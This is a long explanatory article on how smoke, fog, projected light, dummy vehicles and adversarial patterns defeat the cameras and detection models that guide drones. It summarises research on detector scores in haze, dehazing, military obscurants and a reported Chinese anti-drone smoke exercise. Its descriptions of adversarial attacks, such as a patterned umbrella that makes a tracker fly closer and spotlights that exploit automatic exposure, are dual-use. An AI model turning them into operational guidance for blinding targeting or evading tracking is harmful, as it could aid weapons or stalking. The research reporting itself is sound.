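# Smoke, decoys and projected light against drone vision, and the defences tried

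## How a drone's camera finds and follows an object

Vision-guided drones find and follow objects with a camera and a trained image model. A computer, usually on board, runs the model on the video, picks out a person or a vehicle, and converts the object's position in the picture into flight commands. Makers favour cameras because they cost little and fit easily on a small aircraft (called an uncrewed aerial vehicle, or UAV, in technical papers). But anything that spoils the picture also spoils the commands, whether it is drifting smoke, a lamp pointed at the lens, a dummy vehicle or a printed pattern.

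Some people want a drone's camera to keep tracking its target, and others want it to lose the target. *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) lists search and rescue among the uses that need real-time detection. That work may take a drone into smoke or fog, where the rescue crew needs the camera to keep tracking a person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports that police departments in the United States already follow people with tracking drones. It also lists border control, stalking, and drones that carry explosives or weapons. Someone followed by a stalker's drone wants the camera to lose them. Armies want their own drones to keep tracking targets and enemy drones to lose them.

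### From light to flight command

A lens focuses light from the scene onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects light for a short time, called the exposure, and outputs a number. Too much light saturates the cells, so they all output the same maximum value and the detail is lost. Too little light leaves mostly noise. Automatic exposure measures the brightness of recent frames and adjusts exposure time and amplification to keep the picture between these limits. Because one setting commonly serves the whole frame, a bright patch in one corner can leave an object in another corner too dark to see. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) mentions projected spotlights that exploit this adjustment.

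The picture then goes to the detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in a single image. Ye and Kyrkou describe its usual parts: a backbone that turns pixels into maps of visual features, a neck that combines coarse and fine maps so the model can detect both large and small objects, and a head that outputs the boxes and their classes. Detectors of the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") do all of this in one pass, which makes them fast enough for a drone. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then examine each one, which takes more computation.

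A detector processes each frame separately, so a tracker has to link each object from one frame to the next. There are two common designs. In tracking by detection, the detector runs on every frame and a second program links the new boxes to the old ones by predicting where each object should have moved and sometimes by comparing appearance. One such program, ByteTrack, matches the high-confidence boxes first and then tries to match the low-confidence ones, because a half-hidden object often produces a low-confidence box. In single-object tracking, the tracker stores a picture of the chosen object, called the template, at the start and searches each later frame for the best match. Xie and colleagues explain that it produces several candidate boxes, each with a centre, width, height and score, and keeps the one with the highest score. It searches only part of the frame, and the size of that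 part depends on the previous box, so an error in one frame can carry into the next.

The final step turns a box into motion. *Learning Approach to Efficient Vision-based Active Tracking of a Flying Target* (2025), which deals with one drone chasing another in simulation, gives the rule in its simplest form:

- sideways speed = k₁ × (u − u₀)
- vertical speed = k₂ × (v − v₀)
- forward speed = k₃ × (d − d₀)

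Here (u, v) is the object's position in the image, (u₀, v₀) is the image centre, d is the estimated distance to the object, and d₀ is the distance the drone should keep. The k's are constants that engineers tune. The drone moves until all three errors are zero, which puts the object in the centre of the image at the right distance.

A single ordinary camera does not measure the distance d, so many drones infer it from the size of the box around the target. Ungureanu and Spînu (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Intelligence on Low-Cost UAVs*, did this on a DJI Tello, a cheap consumer drone, using the area of the box around a person's face. Apparent width is inversely proportional to distance, and area to the square of distance. If the box shrinks to a quarter of its former area, the drone therefore treats the person as twice as far away and flies forward. The rule does not check whether the person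 moved or the box is wrong. Xie and colleagues exploited this with a patterned umbrella that shrinks the box, which makes the drone fly closer.

A separate unit, the flight controller, carries out the commands and keeps the aircraft level. In *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (2025), for example, an onboard Jetson computer processes the images and sends commands to a PX4 flight controller, which has three control loops. The flight controller that Xie and colleagues used has inertial sensors and satellite positioning, so an aircraft that loses the picture need not fall, though it loses its instructions about where to go.

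Drones are programmed to follow objects in different ways. Ungureanu and Spînu's drone stops after a set number of frames without a face and waits in a scanning mode for the face to return. In their indoor trials, it found the face again within two seconds in 89% of temporary occlusions. On the drone that Xie and colleagues built, an operator draws a box around a person in the video, a detector tightens the box once, and a single-object tracker then follows the person. The control program ignores any result below a set confidence. A study that measures only how well a detector works in smoke is therefore more relevant to the first kind of drone than to the second, which uses its detector only before the chase begins.

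### Boxes, confidence and scores

For each image, a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence from 0 to 1. The confidence is best read as a ranking score, because a value of 0.8 does not guarantee that the box is right eight times in ten, especially in conditions missing from the training images. The system's builder sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more objects.

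To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a hand-drawn box of the same class. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the traditional minimum is 0.5. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe the rest of the procedure in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*.

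Suppose an aerial photograph shows five cars and the detector outputs six boxes, four of them correct. The table ranks the boxes by confidence. At each row, recall is the share of the five cars found so far, and precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct.

| Box | Confidence | Right? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
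| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.70 | yes | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.55 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.40 | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the drone acts on the first five boxes, which gives a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.60. At 0.85 it acts on two boxes, both correct, and misses three cars. Average precision (AP) summarises the results across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises by 0.20 with each correct box, so the area is 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.68. The fifth car, which no box covers, adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Many studies also average over increasingly strict overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, a convention that *Deep Learning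 for Generic Object Detection* (2018) traces to COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. mAP@0.5 uses only the most lenient of these, 0.5.

AP is a fair way to compare two detectors but a poor guide to whether a given drone keeps its target, especially in haze, because it depends on the order of the boxes' confidences and not on their values. If thin haze halved every confidence in the table and changed nothing else, the order would be the same and AP would still be 0.68. But the best box would have a confidence of 0.475, so a drone with a threshold of 0.5 would detect nothing, and its recall would drop from 0.60 to zero. Real haze also disturbs the order, so AP usually falls, but it may fall much less than recall at the threshold the drone uses.

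### Why the view from the air is hard in clear weather

Small objects such as cars can be hard to detect from above a city even in clean air, because they span few pixels. In a frame 4,000 pixels wide that covers 200 metres of ground, a car 4.5 metres long spans 90 pixels. Detectors usually work on a reduced copy of the frame, 640 pixels wide in Ye and Kyrkou's experiments. At that size, the car is about 14 pixels long and 6 wide.

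Such sizes are normal in drone images. More than half of the objects in VisDrone, a standard collection of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) puts the share at 68% and *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) at 54%, but the two start from different totals of labelled objects, so the exact share is uncertain. In COCO, the share of small objects is 41%. Small position errors also reduce the overlap score more for small boxes. If a 100-pixel square is shifted two pixels horizontally and two vertically, its overlap with the true box is still 0.92. The same shift reduces the overlap of a 10-pixel square to 0.47, which counts as a miss.

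Viewpoint is the next difficulty. A drone may photograph a car from directly above, from the side, or at any angle between, and the car looks different each time. Ye and Kyrkou trained the same detector design on VisDrone and on a collection of Cypriot traffic images with a uniform top-down view. It scored an mAP@0.5 of 47.8 on VisDrone and 95.7 on the Cypriot images. This comparison overstates the benefit of a uniform view, because VisDrone has ten classes, including bicycles (21.3) and awning-covered tricycles (23.1), while the Cypriot set has three. For cars alone the scores are 84.3 and 98.5, which is still a gap of 14 points. The Cypriot score was higher even though those drones flew at 150 to 250 metres, so height alone evidently does not make a scene hard.

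Camera movement blurs the image. If a camera with 4,000 pixels across an 80-degree view turns at 20 degrees a second, each point smears over about 10 pixels in a hundredth of a second. Movement also causes errors in trackers that predict an object's next position from its last few, because a jolt to the drone shifts everything in the picture at once. Newer trackers estimate the camera's movement and subtract it. Detection scores can fail to show these tracking problems. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026), for example, uses drone video but scores each frame separately and doesn't measure whether the tracker kept following the object.

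Better models help, but a drone has to carry and power the computer that runs them. On a small onboard computer limited to 10 watts, Ye and Kyrkou's lightest model processed 43.7 images a second with an mAP@0.5 of 37.6. A medium-sized model reached 46.3 but processed only 11.5 images a second, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel nearly 90 centimetres between results. Running the detector separately on overlapping tiles of the picture can raise AP on aerial images by up to 14.5%, according to figures Ye and Kyrkou quote, but each tile requires another run of the model.

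### Three ways to break the chain

The simplest way to defeat the camera is to stop it from forming a usable image of the object. A cloud of particles between lens and object scatters or absorbs the light that would have formed the image, and a strong light shone into the lens saturates the sensor. The detector then outputs no box, or a box with low confidence, and a drone like Ungureanu and Spînu's stops and searches. Software cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded, but a second sensor of another kind may still detect the object.

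Thin smoke blocks less detail than thick smoke, but it also makes the picture look unlike the training images. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It is a real risk here because, as Ye and Kyrkou point out, most drone image collections come from days with good weather. Retraining on hazy images can help with the mismatch, but it can't restore detail lost when smoke blocks light from reaching the camera.

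An attacker can also leave the camera working and show it something false. A dummy vehicle copies the shape and markings of a real one, and a projector can put the image of a person on a road. The detector may be working as its builders intended, because the picture does contain something that looks like a truck. The likely result is a high-confidence box in the wrong place, which no confidence threshold will filter out, and the flight rule acts on it as it would on any other box.

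Adversarial patterns exploit weaknesses that the model picked up in training. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define the basic case as a small change to an image that alters the model's answer. A digital attack changes the pixels directly, while a physical attack changes the object or its surroundings and so has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, and may know how the model works internally or see only its outputs.

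Researchers still dispute why such small changes work. One explanation is that a model adds up evidence from thousands of pixels, so tiny changes in the right directions accumulate. In an example from Guesmi and colleagues, shifting each input value by 0.5 raises a simple classifier's confidence in one class from 12% to 82%. Another explanation is that gaps in the training data leave the boundaries between classes badly placed. Under either explanation, the pattern's effect depends on the model, so a pattern computed against one detector may not work on another, whereas a thick cloud of smoke blocks the view of every visible-light camera behind it.

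It is hard to tell how much these attacks matter in flight, even though many have been published. Sharifi and colleagues find that researchers have tried few of the defences on actual small drones, and that most studies report detection scores without examining how errors affect the aircraft's behaviour.

### The drone's own camera and the camera that watches for drones

Two bodies of research use nearly the same vocabulary for opposite situations. In the first, the camera is on the drone and the object is a person or vehicle below, while in the second, the camera points at the sky and the object is the drone. *SimD3* (2026) belongs to the second group, and its detectors must find a drone that covers few pixels and tell it apart from birds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) also belongs to the second group, but it cites a work from the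 first, HazyDet, which is a collection by Changfeng Feng and colleagues of hazy scenes photographed from drones.

Cameras that watch for drones and cameras carried by drones share detectors, scores and the physics of fog, so a finding about one is some evidence about the other, though weak evidence for exact numbers. A camera pointed at the sky often has a plain background and may stand on a fixed mount, whereas a drone looks down on streets full of similar objects while it moves. The consequences of a miss also differ. If fog cuts recall, an intruding drone gets past a camera guarding an airport, while a drone using its own camera loses whatever it was following.

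## How a cloud of particles hides an object from a camera

The particles in a cloud between a camera and an object remove some of the light coming from the object, which makes it look fainter. They also scatter other light, mostly sunlight, into the lens, which covers the object with a pale veil. The same simple physics applies to smoke and fog, and to cameras in the air and on the ground.

### Less light from the object

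The cloud acts like a stack of thin slices, each of which removes, say, 1% of the light that reaches it. After one slice 99% of the light remains, after two 98.01%, and after 100 about 37% (0.99^100). Another 100 slices reduce the light by the same factor, to about 13%.

Transmittance, written t, is the share of the light that gets straight through, from 0 to 1. Light that particles absorb and light that they scatter out of the line of sight both count as lost. Optical depth, written τ (the Greek letter tau), measures how much cloud the light has crossed, and each 1% slice adds about 0.01 to it. As the slices become thinner and more numerous, the repeated multiplication turns into an exponential:

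t = exp(−τ), or equally τ = −ln t

Each added unit of optical depth therefore cuts the direct light to about 37% of what it was. Optical depths add along the line of sight, while transmittances multiply. If a cloud of optical depth 1 sits in front of a cloud of optical depth 2, the total is 3, and about 5% of the direct light gets through both.

Optical depth depends on how many particles lie along the line of sight and how strongly each one blocks light. A shallow, dense cloud can have the same optical depth as a deep, sparse one, in which case both block the same fraction of the direct light.

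### Scattered light adds a veil

Each slice also sends some scattered light towards the camera. If every slice replaces the small share of light that it removes with the same share of some fixed brightness A, adding up the slices gives the atmospheric scattering model. Narayanan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth*, write it this way:

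I(x) = t(x) J(x) + (1 − t(x)) A

Here x is a position in the picture, I(x) is the brightness the camera records there, and J(x) is the brightness it would record in clear air. The transmittance t(x) can vary across the picture. A, which the paper calls the global atmospheric light, is the brightness of a cloud so thick that nothing shows through it. The camera records the clear scene when t is 1 and only A when t is 0.

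Suppose a car has brightness J₁ in clear air and the road beside it has brightness J₂. If the cloud is equally thick in front of both, the veil (1 − t)A is the same for both, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

I₁ − I₂ = t (J₁ − J₂)

So the difference between object and background shrinks to t times its original value. The table shows this for a car at grey level 60 on a road at grey level 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), behind a cloud with A = 200.

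| Optical depth | Transmittance | Car | Road | Difference | Difference as a share of the road's brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 148 | 163 | 15 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 181 | 186 | 5 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 193 | 195 | 2 | 1% |

Every camera also adds noise, a random variation from pixel to pixel. Noise of about 2 levels is small compared with a difference of 15 levels, but as large as the difference that remains at optical depth 3. At that depth, a single pixel gives almost no indication of whether it shows car or road.

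A large object stays detectable in slightly thicker smoke than this comparison suggests, because random errors partly cancel when averaged over many pixels. A car 14 pixels long and 6 wide covers 84 pixels, and the noise in their average is only about 0.2 levels. At optical depth 3, a program that knew where to look could still find a faint patch 2 levels darker than the road. But it could hardly tell that the patch was a car rather than a shadow or a stain, because the details that distinguish a car disappear before its outline does. A windscreen that is 10 levels darker than the roof in clear air is less than 4 levels darker at optical depth 1 and only half a level darker at optical depth 3, and it covers only a few pixels.

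Noise also limits what software can recover. Software with exact values of t and A could solve the model for J by subtracting the veil and dividing by t. At optical depth 3, that means multiplying by 20, which restores the difference of 2 levels to 40 but also raises the noise from 2 levels to 40.

Automatic exposure can make the loss worse. The cloud in the example nearly doubles the brightness of the road. If the camera halves its exposure in response, it also halves the recorded difference between car and road, while the noise from its electronics stays about the same.

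The model describes the amount of light that reaches the sensor. Most cameras then apply a tone curve, so the grey levels in a finished picture follow the model only roughly. The model leaves out light that bounces between particles and reaches the lens from slightly the wrong direction, which blurs edges. It also treats the clear scene J as fixed, although a cloud above a car shades the car and softens its shadow.

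### How a transmissometer measures a cloud

A transmissometer measures transmittance directly. It has a light source, usually a laser, at one end of a path and a light sensor at the other. Operators record the power that reaches the sensor in clear air, let the cloud drift across the path, and record the power again. The transmittance, t, is the second reading divided by the first. If the sensor receives 4 units of power in clear air and 1 unit through the smoke, t is 0.25 and the optical depth is about 1.4.

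Narayanan and colleagues measured the transmittance of real smoke on a US Army test range while a drone and a ground robot photographed vehicles and mannequins through it for an image collection called A2I2-Haze. Over the trials, transmittance fell from 100% to below 1%, which corresponds to optical depths from 0 to more than 4.6. At transmittance below 1%, the 40 levels in the example would shrink to less than half a level. The team synchronised the readings with the drone's and robot's clocks so that researchers could match each picture to a measured density of smoke.

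As a second method, the team set up black and white boards among the objects. The boards are useful because, in the scattering model, the veil brightens black and white equally, so the difference between them is multiplied by t whatever the value of A. If the two differ by 200 grey levels in clear air and by 50 in smoke, the transmittance between board and camera is 0.25.

The boards' one advantage over the laser is that they measure along the camera's own line of sight. A transmissometer near the ground measures a horizontal path through the cloud, while a drone looks down through it. The laser also used a single wavelength, 625 nanometres, which is red light, so its readings are a good guide to what an ordinary camera loses but a poor guide to what a thermal camera loses.

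### Sunlight and the direction of view

The brightness of the veil depends on both the cloud and the light falling on it. Particles about as large as the wavelength of light, or larger, scatter most of the light close to its original direction. Drivers see this effect when a dirty windscreen turns white against a low sun. Similarly, a drone's camera pointed towards the sun through smoke usually records a much brighter veil than it would if it viewed the same smoke with the sun behind the camera.

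At optical depth 1, the car and the road differ by 15 levels. With a bright veil (A = 200), that difference is 9% of the road's brightness. If the cloud is in shadow and A is only 40, the difference is still 15 levels but is 24% of the road's brightness, and the camera can enlarge it with a longer exposure. At night the sunlit veil disappears, but a drone with a lamp near its lens creates a new one because the particles scatter the lamp's light straight back, as fog does with a car's full-beam headlights.

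The direction of view also changes how much smoke the light crosses. Suppose smoke lies over the ground in a flat, even layer with an optical depth of 1 from top to bottom. A camera looking straight down receives 37% of the direct light. At 45 degrees from the vertical, the path through the layer is 1.41 times as long, and 24% of the light gets through. At 70 degrees, the path is 2.9 times as long, and only about 5% gets through. A drone could therefore fail to see a vehicle from a distance and then find it from directly overhead through the same smoke.

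A drone's height has different effects in fog and in smoke near the ground. Fog that surrounds the drone fills the whole line of sight, so doubling the distance to the object doubles the optical depth. Once a drone is above a layer of smoke, climbing further puts no more smoke in the way, although the object looks smaller in the picture. Simulations that add fog in proportion to distance, as many do, therefore poorly reproduce a smoke screen seen from above.

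### Particle size decides which sensors lose the object

A particle much smaller than the wavelength of light scatters very little of it. This scattering weakens with the fourth power of the wavelength, so light of twice the wavelength scatters only one-sixteenth as much. Air molecules are this small, so they scatter blue light several times as strongly as red, which makes the sky look blue. Particles as large as the wavelength or larger block all visible colours about equally, so clouds and fog look white or grey.

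The sensors on a drone use very different wavelengths. Ordinary cameras record visible light, which has wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off, commonly use 8 to 14 micrometres, and radar uses wavelengths of millimetres or more. Fine smoke can hide a person from an ordinary camera but barely dim a thermal image, which is why firefighters carry thermal cameras into smoke-filled buildings. Fog droplets are often as large as the thermal wavelengths, so thick fog can hide an object from both kinds of camera.

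Any figure for optical depth therefore applies to one wavelength. A cloud might have an optical depth of 3 in visible light, which gives a transmittance of 5%, and 0.3 for a thermal camera, which gives 74%. The particles' composition also matters, because some substances absorb infrared strongly whatever their particle size. The test range that Narayanan and colleagues used has separate obscurants for visible light, infrared and radar.

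The scattering model also works for thermal cameras, but A then comes mainly from the cloud's own heat radiation, since sunlight contributes little at these wavelengths. Warm smoke looks bright to a thermal camera, and its glow can hide a person even where much of the person's radiation passes through.

### Patchy clouds

Fog is often nearly uniform across a picture, whereas smoke from a source on the ground billows, with thin places between the billows. The scattering model covers both because t(x) can vary across the picture. A patchy cloud reduces the scene's contrast and also adds contrast where the scene has none.

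In the earlier example, the road has a brightness of 100 in clear air and 163 behind smoke of optical depth 1. Where such smoke ends abruptly over bare road, it creates an edge of 63 levels. The car's own edge is 40 levels in clear air and 15 in the smoke, so the smoke's edge is the strongest feature in that part of the picture. Detectors rely on edges and textures to recognise objects, and a billow of smoke can create a convincing outline where there is no object. Its moving shadow on the ground may add another.

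The edges of a smoke cloud move with the wind, and a tracker may mistake this for movement of the object. Partial cover can also cause errors in drones that judge distance from the size of the box a detector draws around an object. If smoke hides half of a car and the detector draws its box around the visible half, the area of the box halves, so the drone treats the car as 1.4 times as far away and flies forward.

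Gaps in the cloud help the drone because a detector that misses a vehicle in nine frames out of ten may still find it in the tenth, and a good tracker can keep track of the vehicle between detections. The lengths of the gaps and the covered periods depend on wind and on how fast the cloud spreads.

Gaps in the smoke also make averages misleading. Suppose the line of sight is clear half of the time and crosses smoke of optical depth 4 the other half. The camera then has either a clear view or almost none. The average transmittance is 51%, the same as for a steady thin haze, while the average optical depth is 2, which corresponds to a steady transmittance of 14%. Neither average describes the view at any given moment. For a patchy cloud, researchers need the transmittance at the moment of each picture and along the line to each object.

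Much of the research on haze avoids this difficulty by assuming that the haze is uniform, which Narayanan and colleagues criticise as unrealistic. They compare eleven earlier image collections, some simulated and some photographed through real haze, and mark only one, the 55-image NH-Haze, as patchy. All eleven show the scene from the ground, and none includes a measurement of the haze. A detector's score on these images is evidence about the loss of contrast, but weak evidence about what a drone sees through drifting smoke.

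### Clouds meant to work in one direction

Ordinary smoke hinders the people who release it as well as their opponents. It transmits the same fraction of light in both directions along a given line, so if 10% of the light from a vehicle reaches the drone, 10% of the light from the drone reaches the vehicle. In 2022 the US military's research agency, DARPA, chose teams for Coded Visibility, a programme that aims to make a cloud that one side can see through better than the other.

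*DARPA Announces Teams to Develop Battlefield Obscurants for Coded Visibility Program* (Cooper, 2022) describes two approaches to making obscurants. The passive approach combines several kinds of particle with fixed properties. Raytheon Technologies Research Center leads the team working on it, which plans to test in the laboratory and then in the field. Northeastern University, Signature Research and the Georgia Tech Research Institute work on the active approach, which uses particles whose properties an operator can change after release. Both groups simulate how their clouds would affect sensors. The programme requires particles that are not hazardous to people.

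If the transmittance is equal in both directions, the advantage must come from something else, and the veil is the obvious candidate. Two people on either side of a net curtain lose the same share of direct light, but by day the one in the dark room sees out well while the one in the sunny street sees mostly bright curtain. A cloud that scattered more sunlight towards one side than the other would have a similar effect. This explanation fits the account in *New Battlefield Obscurants Could Give Warfighters a Visibility Advantage* (Toon, 2023), where Ali Adibi, who leads the Georgia Tech project, attributes the effect to how scattering and absorption are distributed in the cloud. His team plans to control it with radio signals that alter the particles.

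In September 2023 this was still mostly a plan. The Georgia Tech researchers had built small structures and were testing how radio energy changed them in a laboratory chamber. They had also modelled scattering and absorption. Toon calls the results encouraging, but the researchers did not yet know how well the technique would work. They expected an imperfect view that was still good enough to tell what an enemy was doing. The last phase was to include a demonstration with an actual cloud in a test room of 27 cubic metres, the volume of a cube three metres on a side. Success there would show that the technique can work, but not whether it would work in wind, in changing sunlight or against a drone that can fly round to the other side.

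A one-way cloud could give less advantage over a good camera than over a person. The veil that tires a human eye may matter less to a camera whose software subtracts it, because the difference in grey levels between object and background depends on t alone. A bright veil still harms the camera by adding noise and using up part of the sensor's range.

### The Chinese exercise of August 2026

Armies are adapting ordinary smoke, which blocks the view in both directions, for use against drones. The Chinese army showed a mobile rocket launcher in a live-fire exercise, Fourlis (2026) reported in *Κίνα* ("China") on the Greek edition of HuffPost on 25 August 2026. The rockets quickly lay a wide smoke screen, and its stated purpose is to blind drones, thermal cameras and weapons that home in on a visible or infrared image. China has not published the system's maker, cost or name.

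A second Greek report, zougla.gr's *Η στρατιωτική απάντηση του Πεκίνου στον πόλεμο των drones* ("Beijing's military answer to drone warfare"), attributes the exercise to a brigade of the 78th Group Army and the video to the European branch of CGTN, China's state broadcaster. It adds that the cloud is meant to block both thermal and ordinary cameras and scatter the laser beams that guide some munitions.

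Both reports are weak evidence that the system works. Fourlis states that AI helped to compile the article, and the footage comes from a state broadcaster with an interest in showing success. A video of a dense white cloud shows that the launcher can block people's view. It does not show what appeared on a drone's screen or the cloud's transmittance at thermal wavelengths, on which the claim about thermal cameras depends.

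According to zougla.gr, the system is intended to counter FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a human pilot steers by watching live video. Smoke that stops a pilot from seeing a vehicle will probably also stop an automatic detector, since both need the same light. But the exercise, as reported, did not test automatic detection or tracking.

The idea dates back to at least 2020. That year, the defence publisher Janes (2020) described footage from the Chinese state channel CCTV-7 of a truck-mounted system with 36-tube launchers, which fire rockets that release obscurants and decoys. Janes is a stronger source than either Greek report, but its account does not establish that the 2020 truck and the 2026 launcher are the same system. Unconfirmed Chinese reports at the time said the truck was meant to disrupt electronic reconnaissance and missile guidance, so the emphasis on small drones may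 be newer.

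## What detectors lose in smoke and fog, and what image repair and retraining recover

Developers can help a detector cope with the unfamiliar look of hazy pictures either by repairing each picture before detection, which researchers call dehazing, or by training the detector on hazy pictures from the start. Most tests of these remedies use simulated fog, and only one of the studies below flew a drone over real smoke.

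### Vehicles under real smoke

Narayanan and colleagues collected A2I2-Haze, the dataset with measured smoke, by flying their drone in a grid pattern at heights of 15 to 50 metres, with the camera pointing straight down or at 45 degrees. They rearranged the vehicles, mannequins and barriers between trials and used two backgrounds, grass and concrete. The training set has 224 hazy images, each paired with a clear image of roughly the same view, and 240 more clear images. The test set has 119 hazy aerial images.

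The team tested how well four detectors, already trained on other drone images, found vehicles. At the lenient overlap threshold of 0.5, average precision (AP) out of 100 was 49.9 for YOLOX, 53.8 for YOLOv5, 55.3 for the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and 69.3 for CenterNet.

We cannot tell from these scores how much the smoke reduced detection, because the team published no score for the same detectors on clear test images. Transmittance ranged from 100% to below 1% during the trials, but each score is an average over whatever smoke densities appear in the 119 images, so the effects of thin and thick smoke cannot be separated. People drew the boxes on the aerial images by hand, so a vehicle completely hidden by smoke may have no box and may not count as a miss.

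Some of the errors had little to do with smoke. The team used black and white boards to measure contrast, and YOLOX often mistook them for vehicles. Using the recorded flight heights to train the detectors to cope with changes in height raised all four scores by 1.7 to 2.6 points.

### How dehazing works, and what it recovered

Dehazing tries to run the scattering model backwards. One well-known method, the dark channel prior, which Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2009, works in three steps:

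1. In each small patch of the picture, find the lowest of all the red, green and blue values. In clear air this is usually near zero, because most patches contain a shadow or a strongly coloured surface.
2. Treat anything above zero as the veil, (1 − t)A. With an estimate of A from the haziest part of the picture, this gives the transmittance t.
3. Subtract the veil from every pixel in the patch and divide by t.

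Suppose A is 200 and the lowest value in a patch is 126. Then 1 − t is 0.63 and t is 0.37. A car recorded at grey level 148 becomes (148 − 126) / 0.37, or about 60, which was its brightness in clear air.

The method relies on every haze-free patch containing something dark, so it fails on patches that don't. If a patch of plain grey road has a value of 100 in all three colours, the method counts the whole 100 as haze and turns the road black. This is a serious weakness in aerial images, where roads and roofs fill much of the picture.

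Newer dehazers are neural networks trained on pairs of pictures, one hazy and one clear, until their output for the hazy picture resembles the clear one. Such pairs are hard to get from a drone, which never takes exactly the same picture twice, so Narayanan and colleagues built Cycle-DehazeNet, a dehazer that does not need them. It uses one network to remove haze and another to add it, and both are trained so that a picture passed through the two comes back changed as little as possible.

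The table shows what seven dehazers did to the aerial scores.

| Detector | AP in smoke | AP with Cycle-DehazeNet | Change across the seven dehazers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 49.9 | 51.5 | −4.0 to +1.7 |
| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | −0.5 to +14.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 73.1 | −0.9 to +17.8 |
| CenterNet | 69.3 | 77.8 | +0.3 to +8.5 |

The gain of 17.8 points is large, but it reflects both image repair and retraining. The team dehazed the training images as well as the test images, so the detectors also learned what dehazed images look like. The winning dehazer may also suit this collection unusually well, because its designers noticed that the smoke lay mostly near the corners of their images and gave the corners extra weight in training.

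Five of the seven dehazers worsened YOLOX's detection on aerial images, but six improved it on images from the ground robot. SRKT lowered YOLOX's score by 4.0 points on the aerial images and raised it by 14.3 points on the ground images. Results for one detector and viewpoint therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even in the same smoke on the same test range.

### How the score falls as fog thickens

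Simulation provides the comparison that A2I2-Haze lacks. Researchers take clear photographs with boxes already drawn around the objects, add weather by computer, and score the detector on both versions. The same boxes fit both versions because nothing in the scene has moved.

*Investigation of UAV Detection in Images with Complex Backgrounds and Rainy Artifacts* (Munir, Siddiqui and Anwar, 2024) added artificial rain to 2,528 images of drones. The training images had no added rain, so as to test the detectors on unfamiliar conditions. YOLOv5m, the best of the four detectors, fell from an mAP@0.5 of 95.6 to 66.8 in drizzle and 47.2 in torrential rain. All four lost more than half of their clear-air score in the heaviest rain. In later work by the same group, quoted in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, heavy motion blur reduced YOLOv5m's score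 to 21.9, and training on degraded images recovered 35.4 points in torrential rain.

The 2026 fog study used ten levels of fog, because three or four kinds of bad weather are not enough to plot a curve. It used the same detector design, YOLOv5m, and the Anti-UAV300 collection, in which a turret-mounted camera on the ground follows drones across the sky. The researchers trained one version of the detector on clear images only and another on an equal mixture of clear and foggy ones. They trained each version three times and averaged the results. The table gives mAP averaged over the stricter overlaps (0.5 to 0.95), on a scale from 0 to 1. The optical depths are calculated from the study's fog formula for a full-size frame, and the last column shows how much of the clear-trained detector's loss was recovered by fog training.

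| Fog setting | Optical depth at image centre | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and fog | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.567 | 0.515 | – |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 63% |
| 0.07 | 3.1 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 73% |
| 0.09 | 3.9 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 67% |
| 0.12 | 5.3 | 0.038 | 0.243 | 39% |
| 0.14 | 6.1 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 13% |

The clear-trained detector lost 96% of its score in the thickest fog, and about 70% of that loss had already occurred by the third of the ten levels. The researchers conclude that reliability disappears in light to moderate fog. Their fog was thicker than those words suggest, however. The videos come without measured distances, so the team used a mask that is thickest in the middle of the picture and thins towards the corners:

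optical depth = β × (√W − 0.04ρ)

Here β is the fog setting, W is the frame width and ρ is the distance from the image centre, both in pixels. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, even the lightest setting gives an optical depth of 2.2 at the centre, so only 11% of the direct light gets through. Most of the drones are near the centre, because the operators kept the camera pointed at them.

A side experiment gives a better idea of what thin fog does. The team spread the fog evenly over the picture, using the average of the mask, which gave an optical depth of about 1.0 for the lightest setting and 2.8 for the heaviest. At the lightest setting, where nearly two-thirds of the contrast is lost, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.492, or 87% of its clear-air score. At the heaviest, it scored 0.114, or 20%. These figures come from a single training run, but they indicate that the score falls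 most steeply between optical depths of roughly 1 and 3.

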